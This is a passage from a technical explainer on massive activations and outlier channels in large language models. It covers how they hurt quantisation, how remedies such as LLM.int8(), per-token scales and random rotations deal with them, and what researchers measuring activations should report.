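| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0 | below 3.9 |
| 2,622 | 20.6 | 0 | below 10.3 |

The last row uses the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B. The median magnitude in that layer is 0.2, so almost everything except the massive activations would become zero. Cutting off the massive activations would preserve the small values, but the model collapses without the massive ones.

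In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues solved much of this problem with LLM.int8(), which splits each multiplication into two parts. The few channels that reach a threshold of 6 stay in 16-bit numbers, and the rest use 8 bits with a step of at most 0.047. The method then adds the two results.

Giving each token its own scale often helps with massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the input to an attention or feed-forward block is easier to store than the residual stream, because normalisation keeps it bounded. With 4,096 channels and no learned gains, no entry can exceed 64. If all tokens share a scale, a spike of 64 still forces a step of 0.5 at 8 bits on ordinary tokens, whose entries are typically around 1. At 4 bits, which allow whole numbers from −7 to 7, the step would be 9.1 and most ordinary entries would round to zero. With a separate scale per token, only the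 spike token has coarse steps, and normalisation has already reduced its other entries to nearly zero.

Nothing comes before the BOS token, so its activations are the same in every text. A developer can therefore compute its keys and values once at full precision, store them, and quantise activations only for the other tokens.

Separate scales for tokens don't help with outlier channels, which are large on nearly every token. One can keep these channels in higher precision, or rotate the vector before rounding and reverse the rotation afterwards. Suppose a vector has one entry of 1,000 and 999 entries of plus or minus 1. Without rotation, the rounding step is 7.9, so the small entries all become zero. A random rotation spreads the large entry over all 1,000 channels, so the typical magnitude is about 32 and the largest about 110. The step falls to about 0.87, and the typical rounding error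 is 0.25. Reversing the rotation does not increase the overall error, so the small entries are recovered with a typical error of about a quarter of their size.

These remedies work on models that are already trained. Most would be unnecessary if a model were trained without outliers, for example by using OrthoAdam and softmax-1.

### Practical checks

Anyone who measures activations should report the results with and without spike tokens. If the two differ greatly, the result that includes spike tokens mostly describes the spikes. It is better to choose which tokens to remove by the length of their vectors than by their position, since Qwen and Pythia models also have spikes later in the text. A cut-off of ten times the median length is a reasonable start, but it is worth checking that other cut-offs remove the same tokens.

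A report should also state:

- whether the text began with BOS, and how long the passages were;
- which positions or special tokens the researchers dropped, and whether padding came before or after the text;
- whether they recorded activations before or after normalisation;
- how much variance the first component accounts for, and how large the error is outside it.

Dropping tokens does not remove outlier channels. Researchers can handle these by standardising the channels or repeating the analysis without the few largest ones. An autoencoder or a compressed model also needs to be tested with the language model running on complete texts, including the tokens left out of training.
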